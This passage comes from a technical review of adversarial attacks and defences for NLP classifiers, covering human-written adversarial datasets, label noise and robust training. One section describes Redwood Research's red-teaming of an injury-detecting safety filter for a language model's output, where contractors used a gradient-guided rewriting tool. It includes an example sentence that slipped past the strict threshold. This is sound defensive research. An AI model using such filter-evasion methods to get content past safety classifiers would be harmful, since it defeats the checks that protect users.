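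The workers' choice of questions explains part of this. Of the 1,130 development questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the 1,130 written without a model. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less. Training data collected this way therefore contains few questions about dates, although real users often ask them.

Training on the random selection mostly gave better results than training on the successful attacks, which suggests that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding. Wrong answers may also explain the difference. If a worker marks the wrong words as the answer and the model gives the right ones, the question counts as a successful attack. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, so such errors probably remained and would be concentrated among the successful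 attacks.

These results are compatible with Adversarial NLI, which found no harm, because Nie and colleagues mixed adversarial and ordinary data and then tested on ordinary data of the same kind. When Kaushik and colleagues did the same, RoBERTa's accuracy on the original kind of question was 72.6% with the successful attacks added and 73.0% with the ordinary questions added. On NewsQA, accuracy was 33.9% with the attacks and 44.2% with the ordinary questions, a loss that a developer would miss by testing only on data like the training data.

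### How much depends on the model under attack

If people write texts to fool one model, the texts may reflect that model's particular weaknesses. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a set of questions that its developers had filtered using models. Most models did poorly on it when it came out, but BERT nearly solved it soon afterwards.

Adversarial NLI also shows that a model's score depends on which model the workers wrote against. RoBERTa was clearly better than BERT on SNLI and MNLI. But on the round 2 test, which workers had written against RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 19.3% and BERT scored 32.6% when both were trained through round 1. The workers had faced several RoBERTa models with different random seeds, so they had found weaknesses that RoBERTa models share. Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa did slightly worse than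 XLNet on rounds 2 and 3, though it did better on round 1, where BERT had been the target.

The dependence is only partial, as Bartolo and colleagues' questions show. Kaushik and colleagues trained three models on 23,100 ordinary questions and measured how often each gave exactly the right answer:

| Trained model | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
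| BERT | 12.6% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| ELECTRA | 22.4% | 15.7% | 8.2% |
| RoBERTa | 37.9% | 26.5% | 15.7% |

All three models did worst on the questions written against RoBERTa, the strongest of the attacked models. People who face a stronger model evidently have to write questions that are harder for other models too, so questions written against an old, weak model are a poor test for a new one.

### A filter that should almost never fail

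*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train a classifier so reliable that nobody could find a serious failure. A language model took three sentences of a fan-fiction story and generated a fourth. The classifier, which had 304 million parameters, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the probability was too high, the classifier blocked the sentence and the language model generated another. A serious failure meant letting through a sentence that introduced an injury.

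The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Three kinds of attack followed, and after each one the researchers had people label the results and then trained a new classifier:

1. **Manual attacks.** Contractors wrote excerpts that they considered injurious and changed them until the classifier's score fell below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. **Paraphrases.** GPT-3 reworded the manual examples, and the researchers kept 12,514 versions that the classifier accepted as harmless.
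3. **Tool-assisted rewrites.** Contractors edited injurious excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients. Clicking on a word brought up substitutes from a masked language model, sorted by how much they lowered the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

The tool combines HotFlip's gradient method with BERT-Attack's word suggestions, but a person decides whether the text still describes an injury. Each new classifier trained on the same total number of excerpts, with adversarial excerpts replacing some of the originals. All the classifiers, including the baseline, also used a form of virtual adversarial training on word vectors, so the experiment measures what the written attacks add to that training.

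For the final tests, the filter blocked any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. This strict limit blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but it had little effect on the quality of the stories because the language model could generate another sentence. Judges liked the filtered and unfiltered versions about equally.

### Failures in ordinary stories and under attack

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. To estimate how often the complete system would fail, they had to correct for blocked sentences. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of the sentences proposed for a certain story. Few of that story's sentences appear among the accepted ones in the test, but a user would still get one after several tries. They therefore gave each accepted sentence $i$ the weight $w_i = 1/a_i$, where $a_i$ is the share of proposals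 that the filter accepts for that story, and computed

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the sentence contains an injury and 0 otherwise. In the example, the weight is 10.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 filtered sentences (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
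| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference here, but each classifier had only two or three misses, so even this large test could not have detected a moderate improvement.

When contractors attacked the classifiers again, the final one was harder to fool. Without the tool, they took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure of the baseline and 44 minutes to find one of the final classifier. With the tool, the averages were 13 and 26 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had fooled the earlier ones. Rewrites that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not removed.

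Ziegler later gave a more sceptical account under his forum name, dmz, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), and called the tone of Redwood's first blog post too positive. A colleague had taken about 40 minutes with the tool to come up with a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict limit.

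Ziegler suspects that much of the measured gain came from recognising signs of the attack, such as the odd wording that the tool produces, rather than from understanding injuries better. The classifier also hadn't learned the adversarial examples well. It seemed to handle the rewrites held back for validation only because the limit was very strict. With an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of them, and most contained injuries.

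He attributes part of the outcome to how Redwood ran the attacks. Redwood told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases instead of obvious ones. The researchers also updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general, but it does show that doubling the time needed to find a failure can still leave very serious failures that people can find within an hour.

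### What counted as an injury

Under the rules, the last sentence had to introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that a known one was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. Attackers soon found cases that were hard to judge under these rules, even though the rules sound precise. In one example, a man says he will text about the weather if he manages to wound someone, and the last sentence is a text message that predicts snow.

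Labellers often disagreed with the attackers. They found an injury in only 46% of the manual training examples, although the contractors were supposed to submit only excerpts they believed contained one. They found one in 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites and 21% of the paraphrases. If the paraphrases had inherited the labels of their originals, many of those labels would have been wrong.

Human-written attacks also made the labels less certain. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test excerpts but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. A third person decided these cases. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers, the test labels did not include "Unsure", and many borderline texts were labelled "Yes". Contractors produced more borderline texts against the final classifier than against the baseline,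 so this mistake probably made the final classifier look easier to fool than it was.

The few misses on ordinary stories have the same problem. Together, the four classifiers missed four different excerpts, and the researchers thought only one of these clearly involved an injury. In another, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean he was hurt or drunk. When the failure rate is only a few in 100,000, the measured rate depends as much on how injury is defined as on the classifier.

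### Paying for attacks, or imitating them

Text from human attackers takes time and money to collect. Each confirmed error in Adversarial NLI took nearly 5 minutes on average, while TextFooler needed about 17 seconds per film review in Yoo and Qi's timing. Kaushik and colleagues' study cost about $50,000 and took seven months. The money mainly buys checking. Few labels in the Adversarial NLI sample were debatable, whereas readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study disagreed with the label carried over from the original for 28% of the machine-altered reviews. Human authorship alone does not ensure validity, as Redwood's 46% shows.

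Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tried to make more use of a small number of human attacks by training a language model to imitate them. In the simpler of their two methods, the generator receives a passage and a correct label, and learns to write the sentence that a human attacker wrote for them. It can then write new attacks. The second method adds a small classifier, which is used after each word to adjust the generator's internal state so that the sentence is more likely to match the intended label.

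The generator mostly recombines pieces of text it has seen. From one sentence about the growing population of Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain resort, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." Sinha and colleagues chose a generator no larger or more capable than the classifier, a BERT model, so that any gain would come from the imitated attacks and not from a more capable model's knowledge.

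They trained the classifier on the first round of Adversarial NLI, with and without imitations, and tested it on all three rounds. They did the same for hate speech and measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a harmless one.

| Test | Human attacks only | With imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 44.1% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 32.5% | 43.4% |
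| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 29.4% | 40.2% |
| Hate speech, current round | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Hate speech, later round | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The methods still helped when they had only 500 human examples to learn from. Synthetic attacks made without learning from human examples left the classifier less robust to attacks written by people. This is a serious objection to relying on word substitution alone, because robustness to a program's edits may not carry over to human ones.

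The gains on the later rounds should be treated with some caution. The imitations raised the classifier's accuracy from chance or below to about the level that RoBERTa reached in Nie and colleagues' experiment without being given the passage, although that model had trained on all three rounds. The classifier may therefore have learned from the imitations how crowd workers phrase their sentences. The later rounds were also fixed collections written against other models, and nobody wrote new attacks against the improved classifier. Si and colleagues' results with stored examples show how much this kind of test can overstate a defence's robustness.

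### Attacks on filters in use

Crowd workers who earn a bonus each time they fool a model are not the people who post abuse or spam. Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers change texts much more than the usual attack programs do, and that they learn from one another's successes.

Researchers have also attacked filters in public use. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists two early attacks on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Both attacks changed characters within words and had access only to the service's outputs. Such tests can reveal a weakness in a working service, but they don't show which misspellings its users write.

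Respelled words collected from online posts would be better evidence on that point. Someone who respells an insult usually wants other people to understand it, so the text is likely to remain toxic, while a program that swaps letters may produce a string that nobody can read. Popular respellings are also likely to recur, which makes them useful for training a detector. But the collection would need regular updates, because posters can change their spelling once a filter catches it, much as the spammers of 2004 did.

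## What the literature surveys cover and conclude

The conclusions of literature surveys depend on which papers they include and whether those papers' results are comparable, because the surveys contain no experiments of their own. The survey by Zhang and colleagues (preprint 2019, journal article 2020) is mainly about attacks. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also discusses defences and formal proofs, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) is a shorter overview of attacks and defences. Later surveys are narrower. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) analyses the components of attacks that edit words and characters, while *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on defences.

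| Survey | Year | Scope | Main classification | Left out or treated briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019, journal version 2020 | Attacks on neural networks for text, plus malware detectors and systems that turn images or speech into text | Access to the model, then technique | Defences get a short section, without proofs of robustness |
| Wang and colleagues | 2019 | Attacks, defences, testing and proofs | Task, then targeted or untargeted | Attacks from 2020 onwards; most of the testing and proof methods are for images |
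| Huq and Pervin | 2020 | Attacks and defences | Character, word, sentence or several levels | Proofs of robustness |
| Roth and colleagues | 2021, later revised | Attacks that edit a text piece by piece | Goal, transformation, search method and constraints | Paraphrasing, trained generators and defences |
| Goyal and colleagues | 2022, revised 2023 | Defences | Training, perturbation control and certification | Attacks get a short overview |

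### How the surveys chose their papers

Zhang and colleagues give the most explicit rule for selecting papers. They took papers from seven leading conferences and added preprints that they considered good and original. Preprints more than a year old also needed more than five citations. Quality and originality are matters of judgement, so another team could follow the same rule and choose different papers.

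Wang and colleagues counted 47 papers on adversarial examples in text up to the end of November 2019. Three were about testing or proofs and only one specialised in defence, leaving 43 on attacks. Much of the early evidence on adversarial training therefore came from papers that introduced an attack and then trained a model on its output, and that same attack is the easiest test for the defence.

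The shortage of defence papers also affected what the surveys could conclude. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training works better than distillation, but the experiment they cite was on malware detectors. Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the first network's probabilities after softening them with a temperature $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)},$$

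where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$. With scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, while a temperature of 10 gives 0.55 and 0.45. The softer targets are meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes. The 2019 preprint still contains a stray editorial note asking why adversarial training did better, and does not answer it.

### One attack, several labels

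Four of the surveys sort whole attacks into categories, and they sometimes disagree about where an attack belongs. For example, AddSent is a black-box attack because it needs only the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues classify it that way, but Goyal and colleagues list it as white-box, and Huq and Pervin list the paper that introduced it under both.

The surveys also disagree about whether some attacks are targeted. Wang and colleagues list HotFlip and the genetic attack as targeted, while Zhang and colleagues list both as untargeted. "Untargeted" fits HotFlip better, because it raises the loss for the correct label without aiming at any other. "Targeted" fits the genetic attack better, because its inference experiment counted only changes between "follows" and "contradicts".

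Roth and colleagues object to such categories because they make attacks look more different than they are. For example, TextFooler and A2T are very similar, but TextFooler ranks words by deleting them and A2T ranks them by the gradient. That difference alone makes TextFooler a black-box attack and A2T a white-box one. A survey that classifies the parts of each attack would instead list it as a difference in search method.

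Sorting attacks by their parts also makes it easier to see what each constraint prevents. For example, some attacks can change each word only once. Without that limit, an attack could turn "quick" into "swift", then "immediate", then "instantaneous". Each step is a plausible synonym swap, but "the instantaneous brown fox" no longer means what the original did. Roth and colleagues also list transformations that have little to do with synonyms, such as words that sound alike ("fair" and "fare"), emoji and invisible characters.

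The scheme suits attacks that edit a text step by step. It is harder to apply to networks that have learned to generate whole adversarial examples, so Roth and colleagues leave such attacks out, including paraphrase networks and imitated human attacks.

### Three classes of defence

Goyal and colleagues divide defences into three main classes, with a fourth for methods that fit none of them.

| Class | What the defence does | Methods that fit |
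|---|---|---|
| Training-based | Exposes the model to adversarial examples or altered word vectors during training | A2T, virtual adversarial training, Adversarial NLI |
| Perturbation control | Finds and repairs altered words, or restricts the direction of a perturbation | DISP |
| Certification | Proves that no permitted change alters the answer | Interval bound propagation, SAFER |

Most defences are in the first class, which Goyal and colleagues divide into subclasses. A2T comes under data augmentation because it adds altered texts to the training set. Virtual adversarial training has its own subclass, and Adversarial NLI fits the subclass for methods that rely on people.

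Huq and Pervin describe DISP, a 2019 method that repairs text before passing it to the classifier, which needs no retraining. One network flags words that an attacker may have altered. A second uses the context to estimate a vector for each flagged word, and DISP replaces the word with one whose vector is close to that estimate. In tests with three character-level and two word-level attacks, DISP was better than a spelling checker at finding altered words.

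Altered text is hardest to repair when it looks ordinary. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the genetic attack changed only "runner" to "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line", which leaves a spelling checker nothing to correct. The Synonym Encoding Method, another defence from 2019, gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same code, so it doesn't need to find the altered word. However, it depends on how the words are grouped, and Jia and colleagues' chains of neighbouring words put "good" and "bad" together.

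The classes also overlap. Interval bound propagation, for instance, is also a way of training a model. Goyal and colleagues put ASCC under training, although its convex hull of synonym vectors resembles the regions that some proofs use. Readers can therefore infer little about how well a defence works from its class. Their table of two dozen augmentation methods lists the type of edit, the task and the attacker's access, but no measure of robustness for ranking the methods.

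### Ranking attacks by published success rates

Wang and colleagues did try to establish which attacks were best, by collecting published results on the same dataset. These are their figures for IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Access | Model under attack | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Black-box | LSTM | 97% |
| iAdv-Text | White-box | LSTM | 93.92% |
| TextBugger | White-box | Character-level CNN | 86.7% |
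| Shifts of word vectors, rounded to real words | White-box | CNN | 86.66% |
| Insertion, replacement and deletion of words | White-box | CNN | 67.45% |

Every row uses the same dataset, but the models and constraints differ, so a higher figure could mean a better search, a weaker model or looser limits on the changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that optimisation-based attacks, which include the first two in the table, are far superior, mainly because their constraints are stricter. That explanation is backwards, since stricter constraints lower an attack's success rate. Roth and colleagues state that success rates cannot rank attacks whose constraints differ.

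The second row appears to report a trained model's accuracy on ordinary reviews as an attack's success rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the method behind iAdv-Text as a form of adversarial training, and the formula that Wang and colleagues print for it is consistent with this, since it minimises a loss over the model's parameters. The figure of 93.92% is also very close to the 93.8% clean accuracy that Miyato and colleagues got on IMDB with an LSTM and a similar training method.

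The survey also concludes that white-box attacks generally do better than black-box ones, but the figures do not support this once iAdv-Text is excluded. On IMDB, the black-box genetic attack is more than 10 points ahead of every remaining white-box attack. On DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia texts, the only remaining comparison is between a white-box attack with 84.7% success and a black-box one with 74.32%, and they targeted different networks. The conclusion is still reasonable in principle, because an attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can.

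The survey by Wang and colleagues gives little evidence for its ranking of defences. It rates the prospects of spelling checks as "low", adversarial training as "middle" and changes to the model itself as "high". It cites only one paper for the last rating, about ranking search results, and no experiment compares the three.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To find out which of two search methods is better, a researcher would have to keep everything else the same:

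- **The model.** Both methods attack the same trained copy, and the researcher repeats the test on copies trained with other random seeds.
- **The texts and the goal.** Both start from the same correctly labelled texts and need the same kind of wrong answer.
- **The permitted changes.** Both have the same candidate words and the same constraints on meaning, grammar and the number of edits.
- **The budget.** Both can make the same number of queries or use the same computing time.
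- **The check on validity.** People judge both sets of results under the same instructions, and the success rate leaves out the invalid examples.

A comparison of synonym sources would keep the search method fixed and vary the candidate words. A comparison of defences would need fresh attacks, including some not used in training, and equal computing time for each defence.

Some experiments come close to this, such as Morris and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack and Li and colleagues' tests of eleven defences. Roth and colleagues also draw on a benchmark of search methods, in which ranking words by gradient worked about as well as ranking them by deletion and took less computation. Beam search had high success rates, especially on short texts. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) found good solutions but needed many queries.

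Even a well-controlled experiment can only show which method is best under the conditions tested. Roth and colleagues argue that most published attacks do not correspond to any real situation, and call for standard scenarios, such as getting past a spam filter or manipulating product reviews. Each scenario would need its own constraints, so there may be no single best attack.

### Conclusions that later work has tested

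Wang and colleagues, like Huq and Pervin, complained that the field had no common benchmark and no standard software for attacks on text. TextAttack supplied the software in 2020, but the revised version of Roth and colleagues' survey still lists the lack of a common benchmark as a problem.

The early surveys also noted that adversarial training might protect only against the attack used in training. Wang and colleagues cited evidence from images and said researchers had yet to show this for text. Yoo and Qi's experiments later did so, with IMDB as a partial exception.

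Another early puzzle was why training on the genetic attack's examples had not made models more robust. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the attack generates its examples, while Huq and Pervin suggest that the examples were too varied for training to help. Neither survey had an experiment that could test its explanation. The later experiments on repeated attacks suggest a third explanation, which is that examples made against one model often miss the weaknesses of the next model.

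Wang and colleagues ran one small test themselves, submitting examples from earlier papers to ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service, which labelled most of them correctly. One example that fooled it replaced "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". They concluded that the examples transferred poorly and that attacks on text were not yet practical. The test supports the first conclusion but not the second, because the researchers did not search for new examples against ParallelDots. Such searches had already succeeded against other commercial services in TextBugger.

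Some statements in the surveys are wrong. Huq and Pervin write that nobody has introduced a universal perturbation for text, although they describe Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers a few pages earlier. They also date one attack to 2008 while saying that it drew on work from 2013. Zhang and colleagues say that Jia and Liang's 2017 paper was the first to attack neural networks for text, but their table includes an earlier attack, which the other two early surveys date to 2016. The surveys are useful for finding papers, but readers should check dates and results in the original papers.

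### From classifiers to general language models

The early surveys mostly describe attacks on small, specialised classifiers. Wang and colleagues' table lists ten attacks on classifiers, all against CNNs, LSTMs and similar or simpler models, and none against a pretrained model such as BERT. Goyal and colleagues include defences for BERT, and Roth and colleagues, in their revised survey, list getting a chatbot to give incorrect advice among the realistic scenarios. They also suggest borrowing a technique used to train ChatGPT, in which a model learns from human ratings. Such a model would score adversarial examples, and the attack would use those scores as a constraint.

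A successful attack is harder to define for general language models because they produce free text. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but Roth and colleagues find no standard set of goals for attacks on systems that generate text. Some attacks try to lower the quality of the whole output, while others try to insert a particular word. In one translation example, changing "Save me it's over 100F" to "Save me it's over 102F" made the German output give the temperature as "22C". The edit slightly changed the correct translation, but "22C" is wrong for both sentences. A rule that the correct output must stay the same would reject this example, even though it exposes a real error.

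The survey by Roth and colleagues is the best starting point for building or understanding a word-substitution attack, and the one by Goyal and colleagues is the best starting point for finding types of defence to try. Zhang and colleagues are more useful for the early history and for attacks that combine text with images or speech. Wang and colleagues briefly introduce testing and proof methods from image recognition, while Huq and Pervin briefly review the attacks known by 2020. None of these surveys adequately covers today's large language models, so readers have to turn to individual experiments, such as those on model size, longer reasoning and rewriting by GPT-4o.

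## Why adversarial training still needs correct labels

Adversarial training can only teach a model the answers in its training data. Each altered text keeps the original's label, with no check that the label is still correct. If the label is wrong, a stronger attack or longer training only makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently.

### Two sources of wrong labels

If an annotator mislabelled the original text, every altered version gets the same wrong label. With four altered versions per review, one mistake puts five wrong labels into the training set. The alteration can also make a correct label wrong, as when TextFooler changed a "riveting" ride to a "baffling" one and the label stayed "positive".

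Suppose annotators mislabel a share $a$ of the originals and the attack changes the correct label of a share $b$, independently of each other. With two possible labels, the share of altered texts with a wrong label is

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

If $a$ is 4% and $b$ is 5%, this comes to 8.6%, slightly less than the sum because the two errors cancel out when an attack turns a mislabelled text into one that fits its label. A developer can correct annotation errors once, before any attack, but every attack produces new errors when it alters the texts.

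Annotation errors can lower a model's accuracy even without an attack. Jindal, Pressel and colleagues (2019), in *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification*, randomly flipped some of the training labels of film reviews and left the test labels correct. A CNN was 87.3% accurate with the original labels, 83.3% with a tenth of them flipped, 73.4% with three tenths and 64.0% with four tenths. With half of them flipped, its accuracy was 49.7%, no better than guessing, because the labels no longer carried any information. Random errors do only modest damage when they are rare, but the errors an attack introduces are not random and may not be rare.

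### How an attack selects wrong labels

An attack keeps the altered texts that change the model's answer. It counts each of these as a success, whether the model has made a mistake or the alteration has changed the correct label and the model has answered correctly.

Suppose a hypothetical attack produces 1,000 rewrites of correctly labelled reviews, and 50 of them truly change the label. The model is right on 95% of both the changed and the unchanged texts. It correctly changes its answer on 47.5 of the 50 changed texts and wrongly changes it on 47.5 of the other 950. All 95 look like successful attacks, but half of them have a wrong label inherited from the original review, compared with only 5% of all the rewrites.

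| Model's accuracy | Successes where the label really changed | Successes where the model erred | Share of successes with a wrong inherited label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |

In general, if a share $c$ of the rewrites change the label and the model's accuracy is $p$, the share of successes with a wrong label is

$$\frac{c\,p}{c\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

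The better the model, the worse the training examples, because a good model makes few mistakes for the attack to find.

More queries make the problem worse. Suppose the attack tries up to 20 such rewrites of each text and stops as soon as the model's answer changes. If the tries are independent, each with a 9.5% chance of changing the answer, the attack succeeds on about 86% of the texts. Half of those successes have a wrong label, so about 43% of all the texts now have an altered version that teaches the model the wrong answer.

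Real attacks don't choose rewrites at random, so these percentages don't apply directly. A guided search finds genuine mistakes more often than random rewriting, which lowers the share of wrong labels. But it also concentrates on the words that matter most to the answer, and changing those is the easiest way to change the correct label. In Mozes and colleagues' study of long reviews, only 7% of TextFooler's successes had changed the sentiment, far below the illustration's 50%. In Adversarial NLI, checkers confirmed only about half of the RoBERTa models' apparent errors, which is closer to the illustration.

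### Ambiguous labels and robust overfitting

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, studied the errors that alterations cause by assuming that all the original labels were correct. They describe the correct answer for an image as a distribution, such as 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", instead of a single label. An adversarial change shifts this distribution, but the altered image keeps its old label. They measure the shift by the total variation distance,

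$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big|P(j \mid x) - P(j \mid x')\big|,$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ is the altered version and $j$ runs over the labels. If an image goes from 100% "cat" to 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", the distance is 0.1. In a large set of such images, all labelled "cat", at least about 10% of the labels count as wrong. This is a strict standard, since nine out of ten viewers would still call each image a cat, and it would pass as a valid example.

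Their main theorem gives a lower limit for the share of wrong labels $p_e$ in an altered training set of $N$ images:

$$p_e \ge \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change, and $q$ is the average probability that the true distributions give to the assigned labels. $L$ limits how fast those probabilities can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For small changes, it rises with $\epsilon$ and with the ambiguity of the original images. If the original images are perfectly clear ($q = 1$), the first term disappears and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem also assumes an attack on the true distribution, which by design makes an image more ambiguous to people. For an attack on a trained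 model, a second theorem subtracts further terms for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

Dong and colleagues use these wrong labels to explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall partway through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this accuracy peaked at 47.4% and fell to 41.4% by the end of training. Accuracy on unaltered test images meanwhile rose from 82.7% to 84.9%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would miss the problem.

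Several experiments support the explanation. Ordinary training on a fixed set of adversarially altered images also led to overfitting, while training on images with strong random noise did not. Overfitting was worse with larger changes to the images and milder with images that several models labelled confidently. In a large network, the error under attack fell again after more than 1,000 passes through the data, as researchers had previously seen in ordinary training with many wrong labels. None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of the labels. Adversarial changes differ from random noise in other ways, and images that models label confidently are also easier to learn.

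The proposed remedy is a soft label, which divides the probability among several answers. Dong and colleagues first train one model adversarially, then train a second on

$$\lambda\, f(x'; T) + (1-\lambda)\, y,$$

where $f(x'; T)$ is the first model's output after softening with temperature $T$, and $y$ is the inherited label. With $\lambda = 0.8$, if the first model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the new target for "cat" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76. The table shows accuracy under attack at its peak and at the end of training.

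| Images | Inherited labels | Soft labels, standard settings | Soft labels, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4% → 41.4% | 48.8% → 46.3% | 49.1% → 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8% → 19.8% | 25.8% → 23.6% | 26.4% → 26.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2% → 15.4% | 17.9% → 17.2% | 18.3% → 18.4% |

Tuned soft labels almost eliminated the decline but raised the peak by less than 2 points, so a developer who stops training at the right time gets most of the benefit without them. The labels used for tuning were presumably inherited too, since tuning used altered validation images and Dong and colleagues don't describe relabelling them.

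These experiments used images, and the proof relies on small continuous changes. Substituting a word can reverse the correct label rather than make it slightly less certain, so wrong labels could be a bigger problem for text, though we can't estimate how much bigger from results on images.

### Changing the answer too easily, or not at all

A model can fail on an altered text by changing its answer when the correct label has stayed the same. It can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct label has changed. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call these fickle and obstinate errors. If $f$ is the model, $O$ gives the correct label and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered version of $x$, then

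- a fickle error means $f(\tilde{x}) \ne f(x)$ although $O(\tilde{x}) = O(x)$;
- an obstinate error means $f(\tilde{x}) = f(x)$ although $O(\tilde{x}) \ne O(x)$.

Nearly all attacks in the literature target fickle errors, in which a model changes its answer even though the correct label has stayed the same. Adversarial training tries to remove these errors by teaching the model to keep its answer. When an altered example inherits a label from the original that is no longer correct, the same training teaches the model to be obstinate, keeping its answer when it should change it.

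Chen and colleagues tested whether protection against one error increases the other. They used two tasks on pairs of sentences: natural language inference (MNLI) and deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates. One attack replaced words with synonyms. The other replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the model kept its answer. The table gives the results for BERT. "Balanced" is their own training method.

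| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack's success | Antonym attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| Duplicate questions | Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| | A2T | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| | Balanced | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

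Training on random synonyms with SAFER made both BERT and RoBERTa much less fickle but more obstinate. For RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate on inference rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Training with A2T shows hardly any such trade-off. Compared with ordinary training, the antonym attack's success rate changed by less than 2 points in three of four cases and fell by almost 9 points in the fourth. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how strongly training pushes the model to ignore substitutions. It also depends on the kind of change. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off for duplicate questions but no significant one for inference.

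Errors in the synonym lists may be part of the cause. Chen and colleagues took the synonyms from words with neighbouring vectors, which can include antonyms. If the lists did include antonyms, SAFER trained the model to ignore some of the substitutions that the antonym attack makes.

Balanced training takes each original $x$, a synonym version $x_f$ and an antonym version $x_o$, and adds the penalty

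$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts and $m$ is a margin, set to 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 away and the antonym version 0.3, the penalty is 0.9. Training lowers it by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away. This greatly reduced obstinate errors, but the protection against synonyms was much weaker than SAFER's.

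The penalty doesn't need a label for either altered text, but it assumes synonyms preserve the correct answer and antonyms change it. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the first sentence calls the weather great and suggests going out, and the second recommends outdoor activities. Replacing "great" with "bad" doesn't affect whether the second sentence follows, because the suggestion to go out still supports it. A model that correctly keeps its answer is counted as obstinate, so the antonym attack's success rates are probably somewhat too high.

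Counterfactually edited data avoid this assumption. A person changes a text just enough to change its correct label, then records the new label. For example, "a riveting ride", labelled positive, might be paired with "a tedious ride", labelled negative. The pair shows the model which word determines the label, and the editor assigns the second label instead of copying it from the original. However, someone has to write every pair.

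### Robustness from unlabelled images

The best evidence that labels matter less than this suggests comes from image recognition. An error under attack means either that the model was wrong from the start or that a permitted change altered its answer, so

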